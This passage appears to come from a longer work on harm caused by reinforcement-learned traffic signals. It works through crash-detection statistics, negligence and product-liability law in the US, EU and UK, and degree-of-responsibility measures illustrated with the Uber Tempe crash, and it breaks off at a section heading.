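Let $E$ be the number of crashes the city would expect over some period if the new signals changed nothing. Crash counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of their average. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the city sets its alarm at $E+1.64\sqrt{E}$. If crashes have really risen by 30 per cent, the count will average $1.3E$. For an 80 per cent chance of passing the alarm level, the city needs

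$$1.3E-0.84\sqrt{1.3E}\;\ge\;E+1.64\sqrt{E}$$

which gives an $E$ of about 75. At 2.0 crashes a year per junction, one junction takes 450 months to reach that number, and ten take 45.

This assumes the city knows the old crash rate precisely from a long record. If it can only compare equally long periods before and after installation, chance affects both counts, and it needs about 158 expected crashes in each period.

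| Junctions with the new signal | Months needed, old rate well known | Months needed on each side, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 950 |
| 10 | 45 | 95 |
| 50 | 9 | 19 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |

With 50 junctions and only a year of data on each side, the city would still miss the rise more than a third of the time.

Adding junctions speeds up detection without reducing the harm. Even with a good record of the old crash rate, a city with ten new signals or 100 must wait until about 75 crashes would have been expected at that rate before it can be fairly sure of a 30 per cent rise. By then, the rise will have caused about 22 extra crashes. This is a strong argument for hard limits and for testing signals before installation rather than on the street.

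The city could turn this calculation into a rule by setting a withdrawal threshold. With ten junctions and 20 expected crashes a year, it might promise to switch the policy off after any year with 28 or more crashes. If the policy had no effect on crash risk, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 5 per cent of years. The rule would detect a doubling of crashes about 98 per cent of the time, but a 30 per cent rise only about 37 per cent of the time. Checking more often doesn't solve this, because twelve separate monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years.

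The city can do better by also measuring hard braking, which could provide a warning within weeks, sooner than the crash count. If hard braking rises, the city could pause the installation of further signals, while using the crash count to decide whether to remove the existing ones. It should also leave some similar junctions, chosen at random, on the old control for comparison, because a wet winter or heavier traffic can raise crashes everywhere.

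The council should set these thresholds, and name the person who must act on them, before the first signal goes live. A year later, the officials who chose the signals will have reputations to protect, and they could easily blame the weather if there are 28 crashes instead of 20.

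## Legal liability for the harm

In the imagined city, a green light ends after nine seconds and a driver brakes. The car behind hits hers, and a neck injury keeps her off work for two months. The other driver may owe her compensation for following too closely. She may also have a claim against the companies that made the signal or the city that runs it. What she would have to prove depends on the type of claim, the country and, in the United States, the state.

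### Negligence by the makers

To win in negligence, the driver has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was the legal cause of her injury. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on AI, defines a breach as conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

The manufacturer can't avoid a duty of care to the plaintiff by pointing out that it sold the signal to the city. In a 1916 New York case that Hilbert cites, a man was injured when a defective wooden wheel on his car collapsed. He won against the car's manufacturer even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Later courts extended similar protection to bystanders. Foreseeability is harder to establish, but the plaintiff only has to show that the manufacturer could have expected this kind of crash.

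### Weighing the precaution against the harm

Foreseeable harm alone doesn't prove a breach, because some precautions cost more than they are worth. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P\times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

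Suppose the city has ten learned signals that cause six extra crashes a year, and each crash costs $150,000 in injuries and damage. The manufacturer could limit how short and irregular the green lights may be, which would cost $100,000 a year in engineering and delay each vehicle by one second. If each junction handles 20,000 vehicles a day and an hour of a driver's time is worth $15, that delay would cost about $304,000 a year across the ten junctions.

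| Precaution | Burden per year | Crashes prevented | Harm avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit short and irregular greens | $404,000 | 4 | $600,000 |
| Tighten the limits, adding two more seconds of delay | $608,000 | 2 more | $300,000 |
| Go back to the old signals, adding eight seconds | $2.43 million | 6 | $900,000 |

Leaving out the first set of limits was negligent by Hand's test. Comparing the signal only with the old ones would suggest that nobody was negligent, because the time saved is worth more than the crashes cost. The driver's lawyer should therefore argue that the manufacturer left out a particular cheap precaution, rather than that it should never have sold the signal.

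These figures apply only if the makers knew about the six crashes. If, before the sale, they could only have put the chance of such a problem at 25 per cent, the expected benefit of the limits would be $150,000 a year, which is less than their cost. But if a $50,000 test could have shown whether the limits were needed, it would have been worth 25 per cent of $196,000, or $49,000 a year, and about $245,000 over five years. Since that is more than the test's price, the negligent decision would have been to skip the test.

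Hand's test is easier to apply on paper than in court. Juries usually decide whether the defendant took reasonable care without doing this calculation, and they may object to weighing a few seconds of many people's time against injury to one person. Doing the calculation in advance could also hurt a manufacturer's case. In a 1978 trial over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, a jury heard evidence that Ford had left out cheap safety improvements and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

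### Proving that the signal caused this crash

Even if the driver proves a breach, she must normally show that the breach more likely than not caused her crash. The crash totals are not enough to show this, since they imply only a 23 per cent chance that hers was one of the extra crashes.

The signal logs may give her a better case. Suppose the old signals averaged two rear-end crashes a year after greens of under 15 seconds, and the new ones had eight in a year. Six of the eight would be extra, so the chance that the new signals caused any one of them is 75 per cent. Her lawyer should choose the type of crash before looking at the counts, because anyone who searches enough categories will find an alarming increase somewhere by chance.

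Getting the logs and paying an expert to analyse them could cost more than her claim is worth. Gilbert and colleagues also warn that tests for causation often fail for automated systems, because those tests depend on what the makers could have anticipated or on a clear record of how the system reached its decision. As a remedy, Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect when a system causes harm of a foreseeable kind. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

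### Design defects and the safer alternative

In a product liability claim, the driver challenges the product rather than its makers' conduct. *The Optimal Agent*, Haney's 2020 article on self-driving cars, describes the American test for a *design defect*. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk at reasonable cost, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to negligence, which also compares risks with the cost of avoiding them, although lawyers often call product liability strict.

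For a learned policy, the alternative design could be a different reward or limits around the same network. Haney points out that victims may need a highly specialised expert to develop a safer algorithm and testify that it would have prevented the accident. Courts also compare the overall safety of the two designs. If a minimum green time prevented four rear-end crashes but caused five other crashes by making side-street drivers impatient, it would not count as a safer alternative.

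The driver in the imagined city has a relatively easy task because she doesn't need to invent a new network. She can propose a minimum green time and a limit on how much the green time may vary, and an expert can run the manufacturer's policy in a simulator with and without those rules. The *SafeLight* experiments, in which safety rules removed nearly all the simulated collisions, would also support her, but her expert would still need to test for rear-end collisions.

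The burden of proof differs between states. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim in California can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer would have to defend the reward function used to train the policy, which helps a victim who can't examine how the network works.

Haney suggests that manufacturers of self-driving cars offer several driving modes whose rewards balance speed and safety differently. An occupant who chose the fast mode to get to work sooner would then bear more of the risk, and the manufacturer less. A signal maker could similarly let the city choose the weight its reward gives to crashes, which would at least make the choice open. But the injured driver chose neither the signal nor its setting, so the city's choice is a poor reason to deny her compensation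 if even the safest setting was unnecessarily dangerous.

### Whether the wrong policy is a manufacturing defect

American law is stricter about *manufacturing defects*. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a product has such a defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". The usual example is a bottle with a hairline crack. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a reasonable alternative design.

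This wording seems to fit a learned policy that departs from its designers' intent. The makers intended the traffic signal to move vehicles safely, but it caused crashes. If a court accepted this argument, the makers would have to pay whether or not the crashes were foreseeable.

However, "intended design" normally means a specification, while the intended objective is a purpose. The city's controller has the specified network, reward and training, and every copy behaves in the same way. If failing to achieve the designers' purpose counted as a manufacturing defect, almost every design defect would also be one, since hardly any designer wants a product to hurt people. For example, a car with a badly placed fuel tank departs from its makers' wish for a safe car.

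There is a practical reason for treating the two kinds of defect differently. A court can compare a cracked bottle with the manufacturer's own drawings, so it doesn't need to decide how safe bottles ought to be. The purpose "shorter queues without making anyone less safe" gives much less guidance, because somebody still has to decide how to measure safety and how much delay is acceptable.

The argument works better for some causes than for others.

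| What went wrong | Differs from the written specification? | Differs from other units? | How good is the manufacturing-defect argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network file became corrupted at one junction | Yes | Yes | Very good |
| A programmer typed a plus for a minus in the reward code | Yes | No | Uncertain, because every copy has the mistake |
| The reward leaves out crashes | No | No | Poor |
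| The policy learned to favour the main road despite a sound reward | Only if the specification covers performance in new traffic | No | Usually poor |
| One signal kept learning and became worse than the rest | Only if it exceeds written limits | Yes | Arguable |

If continued learning gives a traffic signal bad timing at one junction, the signal is a little like a cracked bottle in an otherwise good batch. The manufacturer would argue that the signal was designed to change. That argument is weak if the manufacturer promised particular limits. If the specification sets a minimum green of 15 seconds and an update produces one of nine, a court could compare the signal with the manufacturer's own standard, as it would with the bottle.

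The city can strengthen future claims by putting measurable safety requirements in the contract. For past crashes, the manufacturing-defect argument probably fails, and the driver would do better to argue that the design was defective.

### The European Union's directive

European law makes this distinction less important. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) has a single test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. Software counts as a product, as does equipment built into a road or building.

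Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Member states have until that date to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If the city's signals went into use in 2025, the older directive of 1985 would normally still apply, even to a crash in 2027.

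For newer products, the European Parliament and Council require courts judging whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. In the recitals, or introductory notes, they add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about the elevator, although liability here is a duty to pay and doesn't imply blame.

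A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company that can still update the policy remains responsible for what the policy learns.

A buyer can also become a manufacturer. If the city retrained the signal without the manufacturer's consent, changed it substantially and put it back into service, a court might treat the city as the manufacturer of a new product. The city could also count as a manufacturer if it built its own controller, because the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. Both depend on whether running the signals counts as a commercial activity. The recitals suggest it could, since they include products made for publicly funded services.

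The rules on evidence would probably help the driver most. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the reward, the test results and the signal logs. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the material clearly.

She may then benefit from one of several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

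- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult for the victim and she shows that what she can't prove is likely.

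The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of what could make proof too difficult. The driver wouldn't have to explain those workings to get the presumption, but she would still have to show that the signal was likely to be defective. A 30 per cent rise in crashes combined with a log of irregular greens might be enough.

The manufacturer also isn't liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but passing the required tests is not a defence. It can't avoid liability through warnings alone or through a contract in which the city accepts the risk.

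The manufacturer's best hope is the *development risk defence*, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew. The defence would fail if a simple chart could have revealed the irregular greens, but it might succeed if the signal failed because of an interaction that no existing test could reveal. It is unavailable in countries that have removed it. European law therefore allows an excuse like Matthias's, but a much narrower one than he describes.

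### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

The driver's claim against the city depends on national law, because the European rules on defective products don't settle whether the city was negligent in running the signal. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. In some cases, a court would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

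The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems before they cause harm. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. It's unclear whether this covers a signal controller. A controller fits the Act's general definition of a safety component, which includes components whose failure endangers people. But a recital describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as protective devices that the system doesn't need to function, and a junction can't function without something to control its lights. A manufacturer could therefore argue that only a device like the conflict monitor qualifies.

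If the signal is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on it, override it and stop it. A system that keeps learning must also have safeguards against *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later uses. For example, a provider would need to consider the loop in which a side street loses traffic because of its short greens and then gets even shorter ones.

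Under the Act, a substantial change to a system normally requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules, unless the provider described the change in advance and included it in the original assessment. A manufacturer could use this exception to get a range of future timings approved together, but the approval would be worth little if the range were wide enough to include nine-second greens. For traffic systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

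The driver cannot rely on any of these duties yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the postponed dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for road traffic, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Once the duties apply, a breach could help a victim under the product liability rules, because failure to meet a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption of defect.

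### California's ban on blaming the machine

Hilbert writes that courts in the United States have been deciding AI cases without any "unifying federal legislation". Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one proposal, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

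The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its definition of AI includes systems that work out from their inputs how to produce outputs that affect physical surroundings, so it would cover the signal. The designers, the manufacturer and the city would be unable to use this defence.

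The ban may not change the outcome of many cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It describes a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

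The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or another party's fault. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this concern, and the final law lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

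That change preserves most of what Matthias's manufacturer would want to argue. According to an earlier analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. Under the final text, the signal's manufacturer can't argue that the policy caused the crash by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the policy would do. The driver still has to answer that argument, and the law doesn't reduce what she has to prove.

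### Claims against the city

The city can be liable through its employees. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for harm that an employee negligently causes in the course of their work. If the traffic engineer ignored a report linking the new signals to rear-end collisions, the driver could sue the city without having to show that the mayor or the council did anything wrong.

Haney would extend a similar idea to the machine, arguing that a self-driving car acts as its owner's agent, so the owner should be liable for accidents it causes. By analogy, the city would be liable for its signal's timing as it is for its engineer's decisions. This gives the victim an obvious defendant, but a court would need to adapt the rule, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee and a policy can't be careless. The court would have to decide whether the city pays for all harm the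 signal causes or only for harm from timing that would have been careless if a person had chosen it.

Another limitation, according to Hilbert, is that this kind of liability is easier to impose on the organisation that uses a system than on the company that trained it. In the case of the signal, the company that trained it chose the reward.

Public authorities may also be immune from liability. Many American states protect decisions that weigh competing public needs, because judges and juries are reluctant to redo the work of elected governments. They usually give less protection to how employees carry out a decision. An authority might be immune for choosing between two approved timing plans, but probably not for failing to repair a broken detector.

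In *Weiss v. Fote*, a 1960 New York case, people injured in a collision argued that the city of Buffalo had left too little time between one road's green light and the other's. The state's highest court refused to let a jury overrule the city's choice, because an official board had studied the junction and approved the interval. A city loses this protection from liability if the study was plainly inadequate or the plan had no reasonable basis. The court added that a city has a continuing duty to review its plan based on how it works in practice.

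The imagined city would be in a weaker position than Buffalo if nobody studied the learned timing. Its council approved the purchase but may never have considered how long the green lights would last. Gilbert and colleagues warn that when public agencies buy learned systems, officials may not know about the technical choices, and the vendor may lack the expertise to judge when the system is suitable. An immunity meant to protect public decisions is hard to justify if neither the officials nor the vendor made a decision about the timing.

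Immunity could also protect a council that knowingly accepted more crashes in return for shorter queues. That may seem perverse, but voters could see the decision and remove the people who made it. The council couldn't rely on its original vote indefinitely, however. Once the crash figures rose, its duty to review the plan would matter, and if it had set a written threshold for withdrawing the signals, delay would be hard to excuse.

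English law also gives road authorities considerable protection. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that a council was not liable to a driver for failing to paint a warning on the road before a dangerous crest. The decision mainly protects authorities that fail to improve a road, and would be less useful to one that made a junction more dangerous by installing a new signal.

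### Naming the responsible company in advance

The driver may have to sue several organisations before she finds out which of them can be made to pay. The UK has tried to avoid this problem for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes continuing responsibility for how it drives. This entity must have a good reputation and enough money. The person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for offences that result from how the vehicle drives itself.

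An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The government has said it plans to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

Neither law covers traffic lights, but a city could copy much of the arrangement in a contract. The manufacturer would accept responsibility for the policy's safety before installation, and an insurer would agree to pay injured road users first. The contract should also cover what happens if the company closes or stops supporting the product, because victims can't recover money from a company that has none. Everyone else may become less careful once one company is named as responsible. The city would still need to monitor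 its crash records, because only the city can compare them with those from before the installation.

### Compensation without an answer about blame

Liability without fault can get the driver her money sooner because it leaves out some of the hardest questions. Under the European rules, she can win without anyone finding out whether the designers forgot about crashes, the manufacturer ignored a warning or every employee was careful. The court would find that the signal was not safe enough and would not need to decide whether anyone deserved blame.

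A payment may be even weaker evidence of what caused the harm. Hilbert notes that about 60 per cent of the awards from the American fund for vaccine injuries are settlements, in which the government never decides whether the vaccine caused the injury. The money comes from a tax on each dose. The fund is a sensible way to help people when the cause is uncertain, but nobody could use its list of payments to work out which vaccines are dangerous.

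If a similar fund paid the city's injured drivers, the signals' bad timing could go uncorrected. Cities therefore need investigations that don't depend on a lawsuit. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. They could discover that the reward was wrong even if the insurer had already paid everyone. Finding out who was at fault would still require a separate inquiry.

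### Objections to liability without fault

Opponents of strict liability often say that it will discourage useful inventions. Haney makes this objection to a proposal by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin. The proposal would make manufacturers responsible for all injuries arising from the operation of automated vehicles once a quarter of the vehicles on the road were automated. Haney thinks this would deter companies from introducing vehicles that save lives.

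The objection is reasonable against a rule that broad. Suppose a new signal reduced crashes at ten junctions from 20 to 15 a year. If its maker had to pay $150,000 for each of the 15, it would owe $2.25 million a year, while the maker of the more dangerous old signal would owe nothing. The city might then keep the old signal and have five more crashes a year.

A rule limited to defective products largely avoids this problem, because the maker pays only when the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The European Parliament and Council also argue in the recitals that clearer rules and dependable compensation will encourage people to adopt new technology, which is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

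Critics also question whether strict liability makes anyone more careful. If a defect was impossible to discover, the threat of liability can't have helped the manufacturer avoid it. But liability may still lead the company to invest in better tests, or to sell fewer units until it knows more. Haney quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought the best way to secure care was to put the risk on whoever decides what precautions to take. The manufacturer makes most of those decisions for the signal's network and reward.

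Strict liability could also make the manufacturer too cautious, because it pays for crashes but not for delays. In the earlier example, tightening the limits would prevent two crashes and save the manufacturer $300,000 a year in claims, but drivers would lose time worth $608,000. The manufacturer would probably tighten them anyway. The city can counter this by setting a target for delay in the contract, though some councils would gladly accept the slower signal.

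Road users might also take less care if they knew that somebody would always pay, though this seems unlikely for crashes that could injure them. Where it does happen, a court can reduce compensation under the European rules if the injured person was partly at fault.

The insurance objection is more serious than it looks. Insurers usually rely on accidents being independent, so that few customers have a bad year at the same time. A learned policy can break this assumption because thousands of junctions may run the same network. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a policy installed at 2,000 junctions causes 0.6 extra crashes a year at each of them, and that each crash costs $150,000. The expected cost is $3.6 million a year, or $1,800 per junction. But if the policy does have the flaw, the cost is $180 million a year, which a small insurer could not pay.

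Companies could share this risk. Hilbert gives the example of nuclear operators, who must all contribute to a common insurance fund. Signal makers could do the same, with higher contributions from those whose policies keep learning or have had little testing. Releasing policies in stages would also help, because a flaw found at 50 junctions costs far less than one found at 2,000. Without a fund or a staged release, insurers may refuse cover or charge more than small firms can afford, which would leave the market to a few large companies. The European Commission's first evaluation of the new rules, due by the end of 2030, must report on whether product liability insurance is available.

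## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

An insurer can compensate the injured driver without working out how much anyone contributed to her crash, but people who want to assign blame or prevent the next crash can't, and the signal had many contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this "problem of many hands" with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed. One operator missed an overdose because she was used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and ignored them.

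Leveson and Turner, who analysed the Therac-25 accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, since each mistake might not have been fatal without the others. Everyone involved could use that as an excuse, but if the deaths required all of the mistakes, each person could have prevented them by avoiding their own.

### How many other choices would have to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure based on this idea. They count how many other choices would have had to be different before one contributor's choice alone decided the outcome. If the smallest such number is $k$, that contributor's *degree of responsibility* is

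$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Someone whose choice wasn't a cause scores 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five other people must switch before a single vote matters, so each voter scores 1/6.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) models a forest fire in two ways that also fit the traffic signal. In the first, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire. In the second, the wood is so wet that it takes both. For the signal, let $D=1$ if the designers left safety out of the reward, $M=1$ if the city failed to monitor the junction, and $C=1$ if the crash happens.

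Suppose first that the reward produced the dangerous timing, and that if the city had been monitoring, it would have noticed the hard braking and switched the policy off in time. The crash required both faults, so $C=\min(D,M)$. Either party could have prevented it alone, so $k=0$ and both score 1.

Now suppose the city also missed a broken detector, which would have ended the green just as early under any policy. Either fault alone was enough, so $C=\max(D,M)$. Correcting one fault makes no difference unless the other is also corrected, so $k=1$ and each party scores 1/2.

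A simpler test would count a fault as a cause only if the crash would not have happened without it. In the second case, that test would clear both parties, because removing either fault alone would not have prevented the crash. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, both faults are still causes.

The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, as the table shows.

| What the crash required | Designers | City | Third party | Total |
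|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Either fault | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Both faults, and a driver following too closely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The designers' fault, and inaction by either the city or a regulator | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

In the last row, the city and the regulator would both have had to act to get the signal switched off. The regulator's carelessness halves the city's score, although the city behaved exactly as it did in the first row. This is a serious weakness if the measure is used to decide who deserves blame, because people can lower their scores by working alongside others who are just as careless.

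A responsibility score of 1/2 doesn't mean owing half the damages. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when one rock would have been enough to break it. Each child scores 1/2, but American tort law may let the owner recover the full $100 from whichever child can pay.

The scores also depend on facts that the parties may dispute. A city that watched only crash totals at ten junctions would need about 45 months to detect a 30 per cent rise. If a crash happened in the third month, the city's failure to watch the totals would score 0, because watching them would have changed nothing, but its failure to count hard braking might score 1, because counting it could have given a warning within a fortnight. Halpern considers it an advantage that his approach makes people argue about which model of events is right, as they already do in court.

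Contributions can also differ in size. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumping 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They give each person a responsibility score of 1/2 and suggest adding weights to separate them. By their own definition, though, each should score 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch, and weights would not change that. If the porch could hold only 99 pounds, either load alone would collapse it, and weighting would give scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

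Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. An investigator can use it to find the choices that, if made differently, could have prevented an accident, but still has to ask whether each choice was wrong.

### Averaging over what a person knew

Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which takes account of what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

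Suppose the designers expect the city not to monitor the signal, and consider three possibilities before they sell it.

| Possibility | Probability | Degree of responsibility | Contribution to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timing is safe anyway | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| The timing is dangerous, and only this fault would cause the crash without monitoring | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The timing is dangerous, but a neglected detector would also cause the crash | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.05 |

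Their degree of blame is 0.25. If they had never considered that the timing could be dangerous, it would be 0, which seems much too generous.

Chockler and Halpern therefore allow blame to depend on what someone should have known. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he believed, but high if he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, a simple chart of green times would have shown the signal's designers that the timing was dangerous, ruling out the first possibility in the table and raising their degree of blame to about 0.83. The formula doesn't determine whether they had a duty to draw the chart.

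The degree of blame can be far from blame in the ordinary sense. In another of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. Each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the execution were a murder, hardly anyone would think each marksman was only one tenth as guilty as a lone killer, because they all knowingly took part. The measure deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

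Averaging works better for compensation. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, spraying a field raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs him $300. If he catches one, the chance that the spray caused it is a third, which suggests a payment of $100. Given the crash totals, there was a 23 per cent chance that the driver's crash was one of the signal's extra crashes, so on the same reasoning she would receive about $34,600 of a $150,000 loss, instead of nothing. If all 26 victims received that amount, the manufacturer would pay about $900,000, which is the cost of the six extra crashes.

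### Measures for policies that act many times

A learned policy makes thousands of decisions, and several may contribute to one accident. If a signal makes three bad decisions and any one alone would have caused the crash, each scores 1/3 on the basic measure. If it had made just one, that decision would score 1, so repeating a mistake would make a policy look less responsible.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the measure to several agents that act repeatedly with incomplete information. Under its methods, an agent can't reduce its score by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, a standard definition of causation often violated two properties that the researchers thought a sound definition should have. When they corrected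 for this, the largest total change in the agents' scores ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method. Because scores can vary this much, a court should be wary of an expert who offers one precise score.

Calculating the scores is also hard, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of choices. Forty yes-or-no choices have about a trillion combinations. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) explores ways to calculate the scores with less computation.

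Other researchers use responsibility while training a policy instead of after an accident. *CARGO* (2026), a study of cooperative driving, defines an agent's causal responsibility as the amount of risk it could have avoided with a safer action. If ending a green light carries a 3 per cent chance of a near miss and holding it carries 1 per cent, a signal that ends it is responsible for the extra 2 percentage points. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they might incur. Designers who include responsibility in training are in effect adding another term to the reward, which they can misspecify like any other.

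In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes measures of agency and intention for analysing an autonomous system's behaviour after it causes harm. For the signal, these measures might help distinguish a policy that systematically sacrifices safety from one that makes random errors. This wouldn't make the policy culpable, but investigators could use it to choose which of the designers' decisions to examine.

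### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency about 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms.

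Learned software probably helped to classify Herzberg, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that reinforcement learning caused the crash. People chose the one-second delay, designed the system without allowing for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and reduced the number of supervisors in each car from two to one.

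Several of these people would score close to 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. According to the NTSB, an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In Volvo's simulations, its automatic braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. If those variations were equally likely, the decision to disconnect the automatic braking would score at least 0.85 on average.

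The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its supervisors and failure to deal with their tendency to become complacent. Uber's managers could have reviewed recordings of the supervisors at work, but rarely did. The other factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

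The criminal case was much narrower. In 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But the company knew that people lose concentration when they supervise automation, and it removed two protections against that, the second supervisor and Volvo's automatic braking. The legal outcome is therefore weak evidence of how much each contributed. A prosecutor can prove one person's inattention from a video, but proving that a company committed a crime may require tracing a decision through many employees.

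People may also judge the human more harshly because a machine is involved. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 1,801 participants considered harmful mistakes by teams in which it was unclear who was at fault. They assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI than to one working with another human, even when they imagined themselves as that person. This fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, although participants were judging described cases rather than real accidents.

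### Benavides v. Tesla

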